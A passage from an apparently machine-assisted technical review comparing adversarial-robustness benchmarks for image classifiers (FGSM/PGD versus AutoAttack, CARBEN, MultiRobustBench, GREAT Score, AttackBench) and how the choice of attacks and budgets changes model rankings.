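Accuracy leaderboards are the closest evidence of how much the choice of attacks matters, because accuracy avoids most of these complications. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scored 326 ImageNet classifiers with two protocols. The first divides a model's accuracy under FGSM and under ten-step PGD by its clean accuracy, then takes the geometric mean of the two ratios. A model that keeps 50 per cent of its accuracy under FGSM and 2 per cent under PGD therefore scores 10 per cent, five times what it keeps under PGD. The second protocol is AutoAttack.

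The two rankings have a correlation of 0.64. Under AutoAttack, the mean score falls from 0.20 to 0.04 because nearly every model without adversarial training scores close to zero. Tiny differences between these scores decide most of the ranks, so a model's rank among them is weak evidence of its robustness.

The averages for some groups of models show a larger disagreement. The groups contain different architectures, so only large gaps between the rows mean much:

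| Training | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Supervised training with a 600-epoch recipe | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Self-supervised training, then fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The models trained for 600 epochs (passes through the training data) look almost as robust as the adversarially trained ones under FGSM and PGD, but they lose nearly all their accuracy under AutoAttack. The long training probably made their gradients less useful to the simpler attacks. Hesse and colleagues say that almost none of their conclusions would change under AutoAttack. This holds for the direction of the effect of long training, since the 600-epoch models still beat their ordinary counterparts, but not for its size.

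The last row is odd because a stronger attack suite should not leave models more accurate at the same budget. The two protocols probably allowed different perturbations. The paper's formula for PGD has no projection step, so ten steps of 8/255 could in principle move a pixel by ten times the stated budget. The correlation of 0.64 may therefore reflect a change in budget as well as in attack.

The attack protocol also affected the study's overall ranking, which combines scores for nine qualities, such as accuracy and calibration, each measured in standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation for adversarial robustness was 0.11 under the first protocol and 0.03 under AutoAttack, where a score of 0.70 was 22 standard deviations above the mean. The top five models under AutoAttack were all adversarially trained. Hesse and colleagues see this as a sign that AutoAttack does not suit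 their benchmark, though users can change the weight of each quality. The problem could equally be the use of standard deviations for such uneven scores.

RobustBench's main leaderboards limit the size of the change to each pixel, but an attacker might also rotate an image or change its colours. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) combined ℓ∞ perturbations with rotation and changes in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. For the ten best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, the ranking under AutoAttack correlated at 0.38 with the ranking under the full combination, and at 0.16 with the ranking under the colour changes and rotation alone.

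With ten models, chance could plausibly explain a correlation below about 0.65, so these values are compatible with no relation or a moderate one. Choosing the ten best models also lowers the correlations, because their AutoAttack scores are similar. A wider selection would probably have shown more agreement.

The three leaders on CARBEN's own CIFAR-10 leaderboard are in reverse order under AutoAttack:

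| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Colour and rotation | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised adversarial training | 85.37% | 41.92% | 70.33% | 21.70% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-34-20 | 85.64% | 56.85% | 22.21% | 6.56% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% | 17.37% | 4.88% |

The group behind CARBEN trained the first model on composite perturbations of this kind in an earlier paper. The other two were trained for a different threat model. The reversal therefore mainly shows that adversarial training protects best against the attacks used in training. An uncertainty benchmark whose attacks match the training of only some models would favor those models in the same way.

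In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) doubt that CARBEN reflects robustness to multiple attacks, because rotating or recolouring a whole image is a weaker attack than adjusting each pixel separately. They ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths each on 16 CIFAR-10 models. To make the attacks comparable, they divided each model's accuracy by that of a small network trained against the same attack. For example, a model with 30 per cent accuracy scores 50 if the small network reaches 60 per cent.

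One leaderboard ranks models by the average of their 180 scores, and the other, the worst-case leaderboard, ranks them by their lowest score. The best average is 67.76, but the top three models on the worst-case leaderboard have lowest scores of only 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47. These three rank fourth, fifth and sixth by average score. All three do worse than random guessing under some attack, so their order on the worst-case leaderboard has no practical value. Each lowest score is measured with a single attack applied to the whole dataset. An attacker who chose a different attack for each image would do at least as much damage.

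Different training choices would also rank higher on the two leaderboards. Dai and colleagues found that, with one training method, more epochs raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. Extra training images improved the average score and left the worst-case score about the same.

A change of budget alone can have a smaller effect. In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2023) ran AutoAttack on 17 RobustBench models, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and ℓ2 budgets of 0.3 and 0.7. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.9485, which corresponds to a typical shift of about one and a half places. The contrast with the Dirichlet-based models may arise because RobustBench models were mostly trained against attacks near the tested budget, while the Dirichlet-based models were not.

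In the same study, changing the images affected the ranking more than changing the budget did. With the same attack at a budget of 0.5, the rankings on the official test images and on 500 artificially generated images had a correlation of only 0.73. Some of this difference is sampling noise, since an accuracy measured on 500 images has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points and many of the networks' accuracies differ by less than that.

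Even scoring models on a random sample of the usual test images can change their order. Rankings based on 10,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet images had an average correlation of 0.907 with the ranking based on all of them. If these rankings covered the five ImageNet networks that the paper scores elsewhere, about one pair of adjacent networks swapped places per sample. The two lowest-ranked of those networks are less than one percentage point apart. Obadinma and colleagues used 500 images per dataset for their main results, so small gaps between their models could also disappear with another sample.

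### Whether AutoAttack is a suitable standard

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) object in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are unrealistically strong. They trained simple detectors on the frequencies in each image, then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of attacked images that the detector missed. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on logistic regression missed 7.0 per cent of AutoAttack images, but 54.7 per cent of DeepFool images and 54.3 per cent of Carlini–Wagner images. A second detector, based on decision trees, missed no AutoAttack images.

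They also object that results on small images may not carry over to larger ones. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the tree-based detector missed 11.0 per cent of AutoAttack images, compared with 4.3 per cent at 64 by 64 pixels. They argue that benchmarks this strong might hamper the development of defences useful in practice.

The results reflect the large fixed budget more than AutoAttack itself. On CIFAR-10, the first detector missed similarly few PGD images (8.7 per cent) and even fewer FGSM images (2.3 per cent). Images from DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack escape detection more often because these attacks search for small perturbations. But Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues also tested AutoAttack at lower budgets and still found its images easy to detect, so a smaller budget may not remove the problem entirely.

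Hesse and colleagues repeat this criticism to explain why they prefer FGSM and PGD, but those attacks were about as easy to detect in the CIFAR-10 tests. One could defend AutoAttack on the grounds that RobustBench's stated threat model does not require the attacker to evade a detector. The CIFAR-10 tests also did not include attacks designed to evade the detector, so they do not show whether it would catch them.

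The objection is even weaker for uncertainty attacks. In tests by Obadinma and colleagues, a detector from the same family performed close to chance on the overconfidence attack. A suite of such attacks might therefore be harder to detect than AutoAttack, even with a larger budget.

### Testing the attacks themselves

If two suites rank models differently, the evaluator needs to know whether one of them missed perturbations that the other found. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ranks attacks instead of models. It gives every attack the same maximum number of queries, counting both runs of the network and gradient computations, and records the smallest successful perturbation each attack finds for each image. The smallest perturbation found by any attack becomes the reference for that image.

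The resulting score, local optimality, compares an attack with this reference over a range of budgets. Let ρ be the network's clean accuracy and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the reference perturbations leave no image correctly classified. For each attack, the evaluator plots accuracy against the budget and measures the area under the curve from 0 to ε₀. Then

local optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − area for the reference)

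An attack that always matches the reference scores 1, and an attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

Suppose a network classifies three images correctly, and the smallest known successful perturbations have sizes 1, 2 and 3. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 3, and the reference area is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. Another attack needs perturbations of sizes 2, 2 and 4 on the same images. Sizes above ε₀ count as 3, so its area is (2 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2.33, and its local optimality is (3 − 2.33)/(3 − 2) = 0.67. At a budget of 2, both the attack and the reference break two of the three images, so a test at that budget alone would not distinguish them.

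In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They ranked the attacks by global optimality, which is local optimality averaged over several networks. They report that APGD, the attack behind two of AutoAttack's four components, reached an optimality of 90.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26 per cent in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the loss function. Two evaluators could therefore run an attack with the same name and budget and still rank models differently.

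A high optimality score doesn't prove that an attack is strong, because the reference contains only perturbations that the tested attacks found. If misleading gradients made every attack fail equally, every attack would score 1.

None of the uncertainty evaluations in the table at the start of this section includes a comparable test of its attacks. Such a test would be fairly easy to build for entropy. The evaluator could run many attacks on each image and record the highest and lowest entropy they reach at each budget. If the extremes for an image are 1.0 and 0.3, the widest known span is 0.7. An attack that moves the entropy between 0.9 and 0.4 covers 71 per cent of that span. Averaging this share over images, networks and budgets would show whether the 150 steps of PGD in Ledda and colleagues' leaderboard are enough.

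For ECE, the evaluator could not build the reference from the worst result for each image, because those results may cancel out. The evaluator could instead use the highest ECE that any single attack reaches on the whole dataset, but this would miss combinations that use different attacks on different images. A search over such combinations, like the optimisation program of Emde and colleagues, would give a better reference but would take more computation.
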